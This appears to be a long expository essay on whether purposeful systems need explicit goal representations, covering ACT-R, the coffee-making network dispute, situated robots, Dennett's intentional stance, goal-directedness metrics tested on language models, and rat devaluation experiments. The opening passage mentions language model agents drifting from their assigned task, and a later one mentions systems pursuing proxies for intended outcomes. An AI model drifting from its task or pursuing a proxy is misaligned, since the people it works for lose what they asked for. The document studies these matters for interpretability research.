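If a trained network handled goals as ACT-R does, the signal for each goal would vary in strength. A probe should be able to find several goals at once, and the strongest should predict what the network does next. The network should also sometimes act by mistake on a goal it has already achieved or one from an earlier task, especially when that goal's signal is close in strength to the current goal's. Such mistakes might explain some cases of goal drift, in which a language model agent gradually departs from its assigned task.

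On the ACT-R view, a suspended goal might not be readable while the network works on something else. In Soar, the goals above the current substate remain available throughout, so a single reading has a fair chance of finding them. If goals work as they do in ACT-R, researchers would need to take readings at many points, particularly when the network finishes a subtask or meets something related to the original task. Failing to find the goal during the subtask would mean little. If the network reliably returned to the original task and the goal still couldn't be read, that would count against the theory.

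Using activation patching to replace the goal a network is acting on might not have a lasting effect either, because a later cue could bring back the original goal from elsewhere. Researchers would have to follow the network past the next such cue before concluding that they had retargeted it.

If the network instead reconstructs its goal, it would work the goal out afresh from the current input, and there would be no stored copy to find. Researchers could test for this by removing the information about the target from the input after the network has started the task. The goal could survive this only if the network had stored it.

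It is uncertain how far a theory of human memory applies to neural networks, which need not forget as people do. There is some reason to expect a similarity, because Anderson and colleagues base the activation equation on a finding that it tracks the odds of needing a piece of information again, and training might also favour networks that keep ready what they are likely to need. But the theory explains little about how goals change as a skill develops. Cooper, Ruh and Mareschal (2013) object in *The Goal Circuit Model* that a later version of the memory-for-goals model and two rival accounts of routine action all fail to explain how practice moves control from deliberate goals to habit.

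## Goals as distributed patterns: the dispute over coffee-making models

Soar and ACT-R store goals differently, but in both a modeller can point to the item that represents the goal. In 2004, Matthew Botvinick and David Plaut presented a neural network that carried out the steps of making coffee and tea in order but contained no such item. They were arguing against Richard Cooper and Tim Shallice's model of the same task, in which every schema and every goal had its own unit. Cooper and Shallice replied with their own simulations. Because both sides modelled the same routine, their exchange is a direct dispute over whether purposeful behaviour needs an explicit goal.

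### A hierarchy with goals as gates

Cooper and Shallice's model, described in *Contention Scheduling and the Control of Routine Activities* (2000), is a hierarchy of schemas, stored units that each organise a familiar sequence of actions. The schema for preparing instant coffee is at the top. Below it are three goals: coffee grounds in the cup, milk in the cup and sugar in the cup. Each goal leads to the schemas that can achieve it, so the sugar goal leads to schemas for adding sugar from a packet and from a bowl. Those schemas have smaller goals, such as holding or opening something, and at the bottom are single actions such as tearing and pouring.

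Each schema has a level of activation, which rises when a higher schema passes activation down or when a suitable object is in view. Competing schemas inhibit each other. Goals control the flow of activation between levels, so that a schema receives activation from above only when the steps that should precede it are complete. The unit for a single action switches itself off after firing, but a higher schema stays active until the model has achieved all of the schema's subgoals. Unlike Soar's subgoals, these goals remain no matter how familiar the routine becomes.

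### A network that learned the routine

Botvinick and Plaut (2004), in *Doing Without Schema Hierarchies*, built a recurrent network with 39 input units, 50 hidden units and 19 output units. Most of the input units describe features of the object the network is looking at and the object it is holding, such as "packet", "foil" and "torn". Two others carry the instructions to make coffee or tea. The hidden units, which lie between input and output, receive the current input and their own activations from the previous step. This loop makes the network recurrent, since its state at one step affects its state at the next. The output units stand for actions, seven of which only shift the network's gaze to another object. A simulated kitchen changes after each action and supplies the next input.

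Making coffee takes 37 steps and making tea takes 20. The network's current input often doesn't determine the correct next step. In every row of the table, for example, the network is looking at a cup of brown liquid and holding a spoon.

| Point in the task | Correct next action |
|---|---|
| Coffee, with the grounds added but not stirred | Stir |
| Coffee, with the grounds stirred and sugar due next | Look at the sugar |
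| Coffee, with the sugar stirred in and cream due next | Look at the cream carton |
| Tea, with the sugar stirred in | Put down the spoon |

The hidden layer has to supply whatever distinguishes these cases. The instruction units can't help, because they are active only on the first step.

Botvinick and Plaut trained the network on four versions of the coffee task, in which the sugar came from a packet or a bowl and was added before or after the cream, and on two versions of the tea task. They compared its output with the correct action at each step, and at the end of each sequence they adjusted the weights to reduce the differences. They also mixed in 267 single-step examples, one for every possible arrangement of the objects, each showing all the actions that made sense there. These taught the network, for instance, that it can put something down only if it is holding something.

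After 20,000 passes through this material, Botvinick and Plaut let the network run by itself 300 times, and it made no errors. With the coffee instruction it always produced one of the four coffee sequences, and with the tea instruction one of the two tea sequences. In the 100 runs without an instruction, it made coffee 55 times and tea 45 times. The first input was the same each time, so the choice depended on the random activations they had put in the hidden layer at the start. An observer would have seen the network carry out one complete task or the other, although nobody had set it a goal.

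### One pattern, several timescales

The hidden layer's 50 activations define a point in a 50-dimensional space, and the point traces a path as the network performs a task. Botvinick and Plaut compared the paths for adding sugar from a packet during coffee-making and during tea-making. The inputs and actions are identical in both, and the paths have nearly the same shape but lie slightly apart. Botvinick and Plaut describe the pattern for each step as "shaded" by the task it belongs to.

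The patterns for adding cream differ in the same way depending on whether the sugar is already in the cup, which the network's input doesn't show. So at the end of the cream subtask, a single pattern carries information about the action due now, an event that may have happened a dozen steps earlier, and a task that began before that. The same 50 units carry all this information, and none of them is reserved for the action, the subtask or the drink.

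The pattern differs between coffee and tea and drives action, but it is much less clear that it represents an outcome, as a goal representation would. It could equally represent what the network has done so far and which routine it is in. During training, each routine always led to the same drink, so both interpretations fit the successful runs.

### The case against schema units

Botvinick and Plaut first argue that hierarchical models have trouble explaining learning. Cooper and Shallice wrote their hierarchy into the model by hand. In the few earlier hierarchical models that did learn, the system had to know where a sequence began and ended before it could assign a schema to it. But people seem to find those boundaries partly from what they already know about the order of events, so this account of learning is circular. Botvinick and Plaut's recurrent network doesn't need marked boundaries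 because it learns the structure from the statistics of the sequences.

The second argument concerns a waiter with three regular customers: one takes no sugar, one takes one spoonful and one takes two. If the waiter has a single schema for adding sugar, the amount can't vary with the customer. If there is a separate schema for each customer, the model doesn't capture how much the three tasks have in common. A designer could give the schema a slot for the amount, but would then have to decide which tasks share a schema. Spreading peanut butter and spreading jelly probably should, but it is less clear whether spreading wax on a car should use the same one. Botvinick and Plaut retrained their network on the three orders, with an instruction unit for each, and it made no errors. Its paths for the three customers were similar, and nearly coincided at the steps they shared.

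The waiter simulation shows that a network can store variants of a routine efficiently, but not that it can work out a new one. Even the first time people make coffee with two spoonfuls, they don't put the spoon down and pick it up again between spoonfuls. Botvinick and Plaut's network didn't have to work this out, because its training sequence for two spoonfuls already left out those steps.

Their third argument comes from slips of action, the absent-minded errors people make in familiar tasks. William James described people who go to the bedroom to dress for dinner, take off one garment after another and end up in bed. Such slips tend to happen where several routines could follow, and people usually perform a whole familiar sequence in the wrong place.

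To simulate distraction, Botvinick and Plaut added random noise to the hidden layer after each action. With a little noise, most errors occurred between subtasks and had the same form as human slips. The network sometimes added sugar twice or left it out, and its most common error when making tea was adding cream. People also tend to slip from a rarer task into a more common one, so Botvinick and Plaut retrained the network with different mixtures of the two tasks and gave it the tea instruction. The odds of cream in the tea were 0.02 when tea had been five times as common as coffee in training, 0.07 when they had been equally common and 0.15 when coffee had been five times as common.

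On runs in which the network added sugar a second time, the hidden pattern drifted during the cream subtask from the version for "sugar added" towards the version for "sugar not added". On average, it became closer to the second version several steps before the error. The two versions are most alike in the middle of the subtask, so noise does more harm there than at the end. Botvinick and Plaut therefore predicted that interrupting people halfway through a subtask would cause more slips at the next transition than interrupting them just before that transition. Botvinick and Bylsma (2005) confirmed this by interrupting people as they repeatedly made coffee.

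More noise broke up the subtasks themselves, as happens in action disorganisation syndrome, in which brain damage disrupts everyday sequences of actions. At the second-highest noise level, 42% of the network's actions fell outside any completed subtask. The figure was roughly half for one patient making instant coffee about a month after the condition began. The share of errors that were omissions also rose with the overall error rate, as it does across patients. Cooper and Shallice's model had not reproduced that relationship, and it needed different kinds of damage to produce omissions and repetitions.

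This is strong evidence for the network as a model of how routines go wrong, but weaker evidence that people perform them without a goal in mind. After a slip, the network tended to settle back into a familiar sequence, which looks like recovery but may leave the mistake uncorrected. In one run, it opened the sugar bowl, skipped straight to stirring, and finished making the coffee without adding sugar.

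### Behaviour that looks goal-directed

In a draft of *Doing Without Schema Hierarchies*, Botvinick and Plaut (2002) point out that some routines, such as taking a walk or playing the violin, have no obvious goal, and that a goal such as cleaning the house means something different when one's mother is about to visit. In their account, a person may go for a walk because of restlessness or because it is two o'clock, without first representing an outcome of the walk.

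They also give examples in which the network seems to pursue goals. It keeps sipping until the cup is empty, as if it were checking for a desired result, and it treats the sugar packet and the sugar bowl as interchangeable. Neither example is decisive. In the training sequences, the cup was always empty after two sips, so the network might have learned to stop when the cup is empty or after two sips. Refilling the cup after the first sip would help to show which it had learned, much as moving a disc by hand distinguished the two Tower of Hanoi programs. The network had also practised adding sugar from both the packet and the bowl at the same points in the sequences.

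Botvinick and Plaut didn't deny that people sometimes represent goals explicitly. They suggested that a modeller could add a group of units for desired states and connect it to the hidden layer. But they claimed that routine behaviour doesn't generally depend on such units.

### The critique and the replies

Before the main exchange, Ruh, Cooper and Mareschal (2005) objected in *A reinforcement model of sequential routine action* that the network couldn't account for goal-directedness and that its learning regime was implausible. During training, the network received the correct next input even after it selected a wrong action, so training never exposed it to the consequences of its mistakes.

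Cooper and Shallice (2006), in *Hierarchical schemas and goals in the control of sequential behavior*, then compared the two models. They took Botvinick and Plaut to be arguing that goals and schemas are epiphenomenal in routine behaviour, meaning that the words describe what people do but nothing corresponding to them causes it. Cooper and Shallice's simulations showed how closely the network's behaviour depended on its training sequences. It had difficulty substituting one means for an equivalent one or skipping a step that had become redundant.

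If the sugar packet is already torn, a person skips the tearing and pours. A model with goals can do the same, because its goal of opening the packet is already met. The recurrent network's training included torn packets only after the network had torn them itself, or in isolated examples that listed every sensible action. If the packet was already torn, the network's context would favour tearing while its input would favour pouring, and its training gave it no general way to resolve the conflict. Cooper and Shallice concluded that flexible behaviour requires explicit goals and schemas that are organised in a hierarchy and have causal effects.

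In *Such Stuff as Habits Are Made On*, Botvinick and Plaut (2006) replied that the critique mistook superficial details of one implementation for fundamental features of the theory and underestimated what recurrent networks can compute. They also had some evidence on equivalent means, since their 2002 draft mentions unpublished observations in which networks of this kind swapped equivalent sequences and produced overall sequences that had not appeared in training.

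In *Structured representations in the control of behavior cannot be so easily dismissed*, Cooper and Shallice (2006) did not accept Botvinick and Plaut's defence. Botvinick and Plaut had proposed several adjustments to meet the criticisms. Cooper and Shallice objected to some of these adjustments and to the lack of any test of how they would interact.

Cooper and Shallice have the stronger argument here. A recurrent network can implement many mechanisms, and Neuro-Soar had already shown that a network can contain an explicit goal. If the theory allows any recurrent network, it is compatible with both finding a goal unit and finding none. It makes a definite prediction only when it specifies how the network is trained and what the network will learn. But the critique doesn't show that flexibility requires one unit per goal, since a network trained on more varied situations might learn to switch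 between ways of achieving a goal using a distributed pattern.

Evidence from people supports the critics on flexibility. In two experiments reported in *A Computational Model of Routine Procedural Memory*, people readily adapted a routine procedure to changed circumstances, and their choice of action depended on more than how often steps had occurred together.

In their 2006 reply, Botvinick and Plaut agreed with Cooper and Shallice that two interacting systems control action, one for habits and one for goal-directed behaviour, and they placed their network in the habit system. Researchers who study habits in animals make a similar distinction. The remaining question was how the two systems work together.

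### Putting goals back into the network

The Goal Circuit model is an attempt to explain this. Cooper and colleagues start from Donald Norman and Shallice's 1986 theory that a routine system chooses among familiar actions and a supervisory system steers it when the situation is new or risky. They compare the two to a horse and its rider. The horse walks, avoids obstacles and can find its own way home along a familiar route. The rider can choose which way to turn at a crossroads but doesn't decide where each hoof goes.

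The model keeps Botvinick and Plaut's inputs for the object in view and the object in hand, and adds an input for the current goals. It produces an action and also a prediction of the next goals. Three routes can therefore influence what it does:

- The direct pathway links what the model perceives to an action.
- The context pathway carries the hidden layer's previous state forward, as in the original network.
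- The goal circuit takes in the current goals and generates the ones that should follow.

Goals can enter at more than one level. Someone typing a familiar password usually treats it as a single act, but after a failed attempt they may attend to each character. The supervisory system can bias the model at either level, or leave familiar sequences to the other two routes.

Practice is a problem for this kind of design. People need to pay less attention to a task as they learn it, so the goal input should matter less over time. But a network strengthens connections from whatever helps it produce the right output, so if the correct goal is always present during training, the network will depend on it more and more. Cooper and colleagues deal with this by gradually reducing the supervisory system's control as practice increases, and by building new tasks from subsequences the network already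 knows. As the hidden layer comes to represent the task, the context pathway can take over from the goals.

In three simulation studies, the model reproduced critical aspects of the original network's behaviour, tolerated noise and followed instructions given through its goal units. Cooper and colleagues also designed it to reach a subgoal from different starting points, such as a closed or already open packet. Adding the component that Botvinick and Plaut had left out therefore addresses the main objection to the original network. However, Cooper and colleagues supply the goals and arrange their withdrawal, so the model doesn't show that a network would develop a separate goal representation on its own.

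### Task progress in the brain

In *Human midcingulate cortex encodes distributed representations of task progress* (2018), Clay Holroyd and colleagues looked in people for the kind of representation found in the recurrent network. The midcingulate cortex lies on the inner surface of the brain's hemispheres, and its activity changes in so many tasks that researchers have struggled to say what it does.

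Holroyd and colleagues compared similarities between activity patterns, because individual units in a network don't correspond to points in a brain scan. They measured how similar a recurrent network's hidden patterns were at different steps of making coffee and tea. They then scanned people carrying out the same sequences and tested whether brain activity patterns at the corresponding steps were similar to the same degree. In the midcingulate cortex, the two sets of similarities matched. The patterns there depended on both the sequence and the person's progress through it, which an analysis of the region's average activity would mostly miss.

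The result suggests that brains, like the network, use one distributed pattern to represent both the task and progress through it. It doesn't rule out explicit goals elsewhere in the brain, and it can't show that the midcingulate pattern controls action, because Holroyd and colleagues measured the pattern without changing it.

### Finding a goal that has no unit

If a trained network handles goals as Botvinick and Plaut's does, a search for a single goal unit will fail. A probe that reads the whole hidden layer could still distinguish coffee-making from tea-making, but its accuracy should vary during the task because the patterns for different contexts move closer together and further apart. During the cream subtask, a probe for whether the cup contains sugar should be most accurate near the transitions and least accurate in the middle. A probe trained at one step might also fail at another,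 because the network mixes information about the task with information about the step.

Patching would work, but it would be hard to interpret. Botvinick and Plaut did something close to it. They held the input fixed at the end of adding sugar to tea and gradually moved the hidden pattern towards its counterpart for coffee. At some point, the preferred action changed from putting down the spoon to looking at the cream. The intervention changed the task without changing any separate goal, and it could succeed only because the network already knew a routine for coffee. Copying a whole hidden state would also copy information about which step the network had reached and whether it had added sugar.

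A better test changes how the goal can be reached. Researchers could replace the usual source of sugar with one the network has used only in another task and see whether it still sweetens the drink. They could also complete a step for the network and see whether it moves on to the next. The recurrent account predicts poor transfer in both cases unless the training covered similar substitutions or the network has a goal input. Good transfer would count against a purely routine mechanism, but not against distributed representation itself.

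If a network does have a goal input, as in the Goal Circuit model, removing the goal might change nothing after enough practice, because the other two routes can produce the action without it. Replacing the goal with a conflicting one might still redirect the network. Researchers who only removed the goal would then wrongly conclude that it had no influence, so they would need to try both interventions on both routine and unfamiliar tasks.

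## Purposeful behaviour without an inner goal

Botvinick and Plaut left goals out of their model of routine behaviour but accepted that people sometimes represent them. Two other views go further. Researchers in situated action, a movement in AI and cognitive science that began in the 1980s, argue that a system can behave purposefully just by responding to its immediate surroundings. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argues that a system has a goal if attributing the goal to it predicts its behaviour well, whatever its internal structure. On either view, it could be correct to describe a network as pursuing an outcome even if its activations contain no separate state for it.

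### Cans, bees and blocks of ice

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, built robots out of layers of simple behaviours that all ran at once. In an early robot, the lowest layer avoided obstacles, the next made the robot wander, and a third sent it towards distant places. Higher layers could override lower ones, but no layer contained a plan. *Intelligence without Representation*, a historical survey that shares its title with Brooks's best-known paper, quotes his reply to critics who accused him of banning representation altogether. He allowed partial models of the world, but wrote, "I reject explicit representations of goals within the machine."

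Herbert, a robot from Brooks's group, collected empty drink cans from offices. One part drove towards anything that looked like a table, and another turned the robot to face anything that looked like a can. Neither part sent a message to the arm, which reached out whenever the wheels stopped. The hand closed when something came between its fingers. The parts were coordinated only through their effects on the robot's position, though an observer would say that Herbert was trying to get the can.

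Agre and Chapman (1987), in *Pengi*, applied a similar idea to a video game. The player steers a penguin through a maze of ice blocks while bees chase it. The penguin can kill a bee by kicking a block so that it slides into the bee. Their program, Pengi, plays the game without an explicit model of the maze. It places a few visual markers on whatever matters at the moment, and each marker picks out a thing by its role, such as "the bee I am attacking" or "the block I could kick at it". A fixed circuit reads simple facts about the marked things and chooses an action. An attack goes roughly like this:

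1. Pengi marks a nearby bee and looks for a block that could slide into it.
2. If the penguin isn't behind that block, the circuit moves it there.
3. If the penguin is behind the block and the path to the bee is clear, the circuit makes it kick.
4. If the bee moves away or another bee comes too close, the facts change and the circuit chooses something else.

Agre and Chapman describe the result as "apparently planful activity". Unlike the Tower of Hanoi rule-follower, Pengi copes well with interference, because it chooses each action based on the current scene. Recovery from interference is therefore weaker evidence for a goal than it seemed in the Hanoi example, since a system can recover without representing an outcome if its responses cover enough situations.

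Matthew Ginsberg objected that systems of this kind need a ready-made response to every situation, and that the number of situations soon becomes unmanageable. Chapman's *Penguins Can Make Cake* defended Pengi and argued that activity doesn't need plans. The markers reduce the problem, since one rule about "the bee I am attacking" works for every bee in every position. But we would still have to rewire the circuit to give Pengi a new purpose, such as trapping bees without killing them.

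### Are there symbols in Pengi?

In *Situated Action*, Vera and Simon (1993) rejected the claim that planning and representation are irrelevant to everyday activity. They defined a symbol as any pattern that stands for something and that a system can use to choose what to do. By this definition, Pengi contains many symbols. Its marker stands for a bee, and its circuit does the same job as the if-then rules in a production system. Brooks's robots also use symbols, because they turn what their sensors detect into internal signals that select movements.

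In *Situated action*, Clancey (1993) replied that symbols in a program needn't resemble processes in a brain. A person writes and interprets the descriptions in a cognitive model, whereas the brain's representations are neither fixed forms nor written in a language. Clancey called it a category error to treat symbols inside the head as the same kind of thing as symbols people read and write.

Vera and Simon are right that Pengi represents things, at least in their broad sense of the word. But even if we accept their whole argument, Pengi's marker isn't a goal representation, because it stands for a bee that is already on the screen, not for the outcome in which the bee is dead.

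This could easily mislead someone looking inside a network. If Pengi were a trained network, a researcher could train a probe to detect which bee it was attacking, and could redirect the attack by moving the marker to another bee. That would look like retargeting, but it would only change which object the existing routine applied to, and no setting of the marker would make Pengi do anything with a bee except attack it.

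### Goals as good predictions

Dennett argues that we can predict what a system will do from its physical make-up, from what its parts are designed to do, or from the beliefs and goals it would be reasonable to attribute to it. He calls the third method the intentional stance. We use it when we know nothing about a chess program's code but still expect the program to defend its queen. For Dennett, a system whose behaviour we can reliably predict this way really does have beliefs and goals, whether or not they are explicitly represented inside it.

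A difficulty is that we can describe any behaviour as the pursuit of some goal, if only the goal of behaving in exactly that way. We therefore need to know how much a particular goal improves our predictions. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, propose a measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. It starts from a utility function U, which assigns a number to each outcome according to how desirable it is. For a single decision among n actions, the hypothesis that the system pursues U predicts each action a with probability

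p(a) = e^(βU(a)) / Σ e^(βU(a′))

where U(a) is the expected utility of the action and the sum runs over all the available actions. The number β sets how reliably the system picks the better action. At zero it chooses at random, and at very high values it always chooses the best. Entropy is a measure of randomness, and this formula gives the most random behaviour that achieves a given level of success, so it builds in no assumptions beyond the goal and the level of success. The score is then

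MEG = max over β of [average of ln p(a)] − ln(1/n)

The average is over the actions the system actually takes. The second term subtracts the score of a random guess. When there are several decisions, MacDermott and colleagues add up the scores.

In their example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and moves towards it 80% of the time. Getting the cheese is worth +1 and missing it −1. The table shows how well different values of β predict the mouse's behaviour.

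| β | Predicted chance of moving towards the cheese | Improvement on a random guess |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 |
| 0.20 | 60% | 0.10 |
| 0.69 | 80% | 0.19 |
| 1.47 | 95% | 0.05 |

The best prediction gives the mouse a MEG of 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions.

The score doesn't distinguish pursuing a goal from avoiding it. A mouse that moved away from the cheese 80% of the time would also score 0.19, because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues note that adding a sign to the score would fix this.

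Separating a means from an end is harder. Suppose the mouse presses a lever, and whether the cheese arrives depends only on the lever. MacDermott and colleagues prove that in such cases the lever scores at least as high as the cheese, so the measure can't show that the mouse wants the lever down only to get the cheese. It also can't distinguish a real goal from one that happens to coincide with it in the situations observed. If the cheese were always in a yellow corner, seeking yellow would predict the mouse's moves as well as seeking cheese.

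The result also depends on which outcomes the researcher chooses to measure. Any system that behaves predictably gets the maximum score if the outcome is its own actions, so measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would be uninformative. If the researcher leaves out the outcome that matters, the score may be misleadingly low. MacDermott and colleagues therefore treat MEG as a measure of evidence of goal-directedness, and a low score doesn't establish that a system has no goal.

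### Do language models try as hard as they can?

MEG also gives a low score to a system that pursues a goal incompetently. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, wanted to separate effort from ability. They define goal-directedness as the tendency to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and calculate it as

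(actual performance − random performance) / (performance with full use of abilities − random performance)

In one task, a language model had to build the tallest tower it could from two blocks. It could measure the blocks as often as it liked, but each measurement was noisy. Everitt and colleagues also tested how accurately the model could estimate the height of one block when that was its only task. They then simulated the towers it would build if it measured every block that carefully. If random choices gave 15 cm on average, full use of its abilities 18 cm and its actual towers 17 cm, it would score 0.67, because it gained 2 of the possible 3 cm over random choices.

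In March and April 2025, Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, all now several generations old. Most fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, but seemed to fall slightly short on the tasks that required measuring. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, then measured each one only once.

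The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, which suggests the score reflects something fairly stable about each model. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, but they were still well below what it could have built. Longer conversations didn't fully explain the shortfall either, because the Gemini models generally did better when led through the same steps one at a time.

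A low score could mean that the model pursues the goal only weakly, or that another goal competes with it. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained the models to keep their answers short, which would discourage repeated measurement. The scores don't show which of these explanations is right or whether the model represents the goal.

### How finely to describe a goal

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) doubt that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively. A tennis player may want to win, to win by a certain margin, or to win within an hour. A mouse may want a particular piece of cheese, any cheese, or to stop being hungry. A researcher has to choose one description of the goal before measuring goal-directedness.

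MacDermott and colleagues computed the best behaviour for an agent in a grid where reaching any square in a goal region earned the same reward. When the region was four squares long, the agent's MEG for the actual reward was 18.9. When the algorithm could search for a goal that fitted better, the score was 35.4. They explain that the agent always headed for the nearest squares, so a narrower goal predicted its behaviour better than the actual reward did.

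Rajcic and Søgaard argue that looking inside the system doesn't avoid this problem. To train a probe, a researcher needs examples labelled with the system's goal, and those labels already assume how specific the goal is. If "cheese" and "food" fit the same examples, the probe can't show which one the system represents.

This is a good reason to distrust a probe's label, but it doesn't make every question about goals subjective. We can usually test two descriptions by finding a situation where they imply different actions, such as offering the mouse bread. But we can't expect a single complete description to settle every such question in advance.

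Rajcic and Søgaard also trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and found that a classifier given their weights couldn't identify which task a network had learned. They conclude that networks don't encode goals directly. The experiment is weak evidence for this because the tasks only involved sorting points into two groups, so the networks had no outcome to bring about. The classifier also used weights, whereas researchers looking for goals usually probe activations, as in the grid-world study *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026).

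### What behaviour leaves open

Even if we know exactly what a system is trying to achieve, its past behaviour may not tell us what it will do next. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) proves this for systems that choose whatever is best according to their internal model of the world. In the paper's example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments. It knows exactly how well each works on its training patients, but doctors now want to use it for patients taking another drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed level.

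Bellot and colleagues construct two world models that agree perfectly about the training patients but disagree about the new ones. Their equations give these success rates:

| | First treatment | Second treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Training patients, both world models | 40% | 60% |
| New patients, world model A | 20% | 80% |
| New patients, world model B | 80% | 40% |

The AI has the same goal and behaves identically in training whether it has world model A or B. It would give the new patients the second treatment if it has A and the first if it has B. An observer could not determine which model it has from the training patients' data, however much they collected.

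Behaviour is sometimes more informative than this. Bellot and colleagues derive the exact condition under which an observer can rule out an action in a new situation, and show that watching the system in several environments narrows the possibilities. But if the system detects only that something has changed, and not how, the observer can't rule out any action. The same is true if the system has learned to pursue a proxy for the intended outcome and the observer knows nothing about how the two are related.

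### The observer's reply

A defender of Dennett's view can accept these limits and say that we should observe more behaviour. On this view, if attributing a goal still predicts what a system does after we block its usual route, rearrange its surroundings and change what it knows, an inner token for the goal adds nothing. Dennett gives the example of a chess programmer who criticised a rival's program for thinking it should get its queen out early. This usefully described how the program played, although its code stated no such aim.

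This is hard to refute as an account of what it means to have a goal, but it is less helpful to a developer who has to decide whether to release a system before seeing how it behaves in those new situations. If the system has an inner goal state, the developer could use it as advance evidence of that behaviour and could try to change it. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that understanding a network's algorithm might reveal its goals in a way that still holds when the situation changes. They chose to measure behaviour partly because methods for reading networks were still at an early stage.

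### When the search finds nothing

On both views, a network could score highly on behavioural measures, even in unfamiliar situations, and a thorough search could still find no separate goal state. If researchers did find a goal representation and could retarget the network by replacing that representation, this would count against a situated account of that network, but not against Dennett, who makes no claim about what is inside.

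More specifically, the situated account also predicts that probes should find representations of the things the network is dealing with and the roles they play, such as the object it is about to approach. Patching one of these representations should redirect a familiar routine to another object, but shouldn't produce a new purpose. If researchers remove an object from the input, behaviour directed at it should stop almost at once, because on this account the network keeps no separate record of its goal.

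Failing to find a goal inside a network isn't enough to show whether it has one. Soar's subgoals disappear with practice, a suspended goal in ACT-R may be unreadable until something triggers its retrieval, and a distributed goal has no dedicated unit. Researchers would need to search the network's whole state at many points, on both unfamiliar and routine tasks, before treating a failed search as evidence that the network works without a goal.

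## Goals as sensitivity to outcomes: the tests from animal learning

When a rat presses a lever and gets food, it may have pressed because it expected food and wanted some, or because the sight of the lever now triggers pressing regardless of the outcome. Psychologists can't observe the rat's goal directly, so they change something about the outcome and see whether the rat still presses.

Balleine and Dezfouli (2019), in *Hierarchical Action Control*, count an action as goal-directed if it is sensitive to changes both in what it causes and in how valuable the result is. Such an action depends on a belief that it produces an outcome and on that outcome's current value. Someone who goes to the fridge for milk should stop going if they learn that the milk has run out, and also if they no longer want milk. If they keep going in both cases, the trip is probably a habit, a regular behaviour that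 the situation triggers.

### Making the food unwanted

Outcome devaluation tests whether an action depends on the value of its outcome. Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one food and gave them a second food whether or not they pressed. According to Nelson (2006), in *Behavioural and Neurochemical Analysis of Stimulus-Response Habits in Rats*, the rats earned 50 rewards for one press each and 50 more for an average of nine presses each. Adams and Dickinson then gave one group an aversion to the food from the lever and the other group an aversion to the free food, by pairing that food with an injection of lithium chloride, which makes rats ill.

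In the next test, pressing the lever produced no food, so the rats could use only what they already knew. If they had tasted the unwanted food after each press, they could have learned during the test to stop. Rats with an aversion to the food the lever had produced pressed less than rats with an aversion to the free food. Later tests confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong, so the difference came from what the rats had learned about which food the lever produced.

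Adams then studied longer training in 1982. His rats earned either 100 or 500 food rewards, one per press, and afterward he gave half of each group an aversion to the food. Nelson describes the results, and the table compares them with those of rats that had no aversion.

| Rewards earned in training | Pressing when no food came | Pressing when the food came back |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | Lower | Lower |
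| 500 | About the same | Lower |

The last column shows that the rats with more training had also acquired the aversion, but it affected their pressing only when the unwanted food arrived. Pressing had begun as a goal-directed action and become a habit, much as the learned rule in Soar's baseball pitcher no longer checked the goal it was originally for. Botvinick and Plaut placed their coffee-making network in this kind of habit system.

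The number of presses doesn't fully explain the change. In another of Adams's experiments, rats made about 500 presses for 100 rewards. Rats trained over two days still responded to the reward's loss of value, but rats trained over ten days didn't. Colwill and Rescorla found in 1985 that rats trained with several actions and rewards stayed sensitive to the value of the rewards after extensive practice. Long training on one action for one reward can produce a habit, but we shouldn't assume that long training always does.

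A rat can also fail the test even though its action depends on the outcome. In *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005) taught thirsty rats to pull a chain and then press a lever, or the reverse, for a sugar solution. When they made the rats ill immediately after a training session, the rats reduced the second action but not the first in the next day's test. In a second experiment, letting the rats taste the sugar solution again before the test reduced the first action as well. The first action was therefore sensitive to the outcome's value, but the rats had to experience the new value before it affected that action.

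### Breaking the link between action and outcome

Contingency degradation tests whether an animal acts because of what the action causes. *Corticostriatal Intrusions* explains that researchers weaken the link between an action and its outcome by making the outcome more likely without the action. Suppose a rat has a 10% chance of food in any second when it presses a lever and no chance when it doesn't. The researchers then raise the chance without pressing to 10%. Food still follows pressing as often as before, but pressing no longer gets the rat more food. If the rat presses because it believes that pressing brings food, it should press less.

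A harsher version of the test makes the action counterproductive. Nelson describes a 1998 experiment in which Dickinson and colleagues trained rats on two levers. Some rats received 120 food rewards on each lever, and others received 360. The researchers then introduced free deliveries of sugar solution, and pressing one of the levers delayed the next delivery. The rats with less training pressed that lever less, while the rats with more training kept pressing both.

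### Two ways to work out what an action is worth

Reinforcement learning provides a more precise way to describe the difference between goal-directed and habitual control. A model-based system stores what each action leads to and how good each result is. When it has to choose, it uses this model to look ahead. A model-free system stores a single value for each action and adjusts it after each reward:

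new value = old value + α × (reward − old value)

The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets the size of the adjustment. If the food loses its value, a model-based system can change its choice at once, because it uses the food's value to choose. The model-free value contains no record of which outcome produced it, so it stays high until the action has led to some disappointing results.

In 2005, Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan proposed that the brain has both kinds of control and uses whichever gives the more certain estimate. Model-free values need a lot of experience to become reliable, which could explain why habits take over late in training.

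Daw and other colleagues introduced a task in 2011 to separate the two in people. Dezfouli and Balleine (2013), in *Actions, Action Sequences and Habits*, gave a version of this two-step task to 15 people, who each completed 270 trials. Each trial went like this:

1. The person pressed a left or a right key.
2. One of two slot machines appeared, here red and blue. The left key led to red 70% of the time and to blue 30% of the time. The right key did the opposite.
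3. The person pressed left or right again to play the machine, and won money or nothing.

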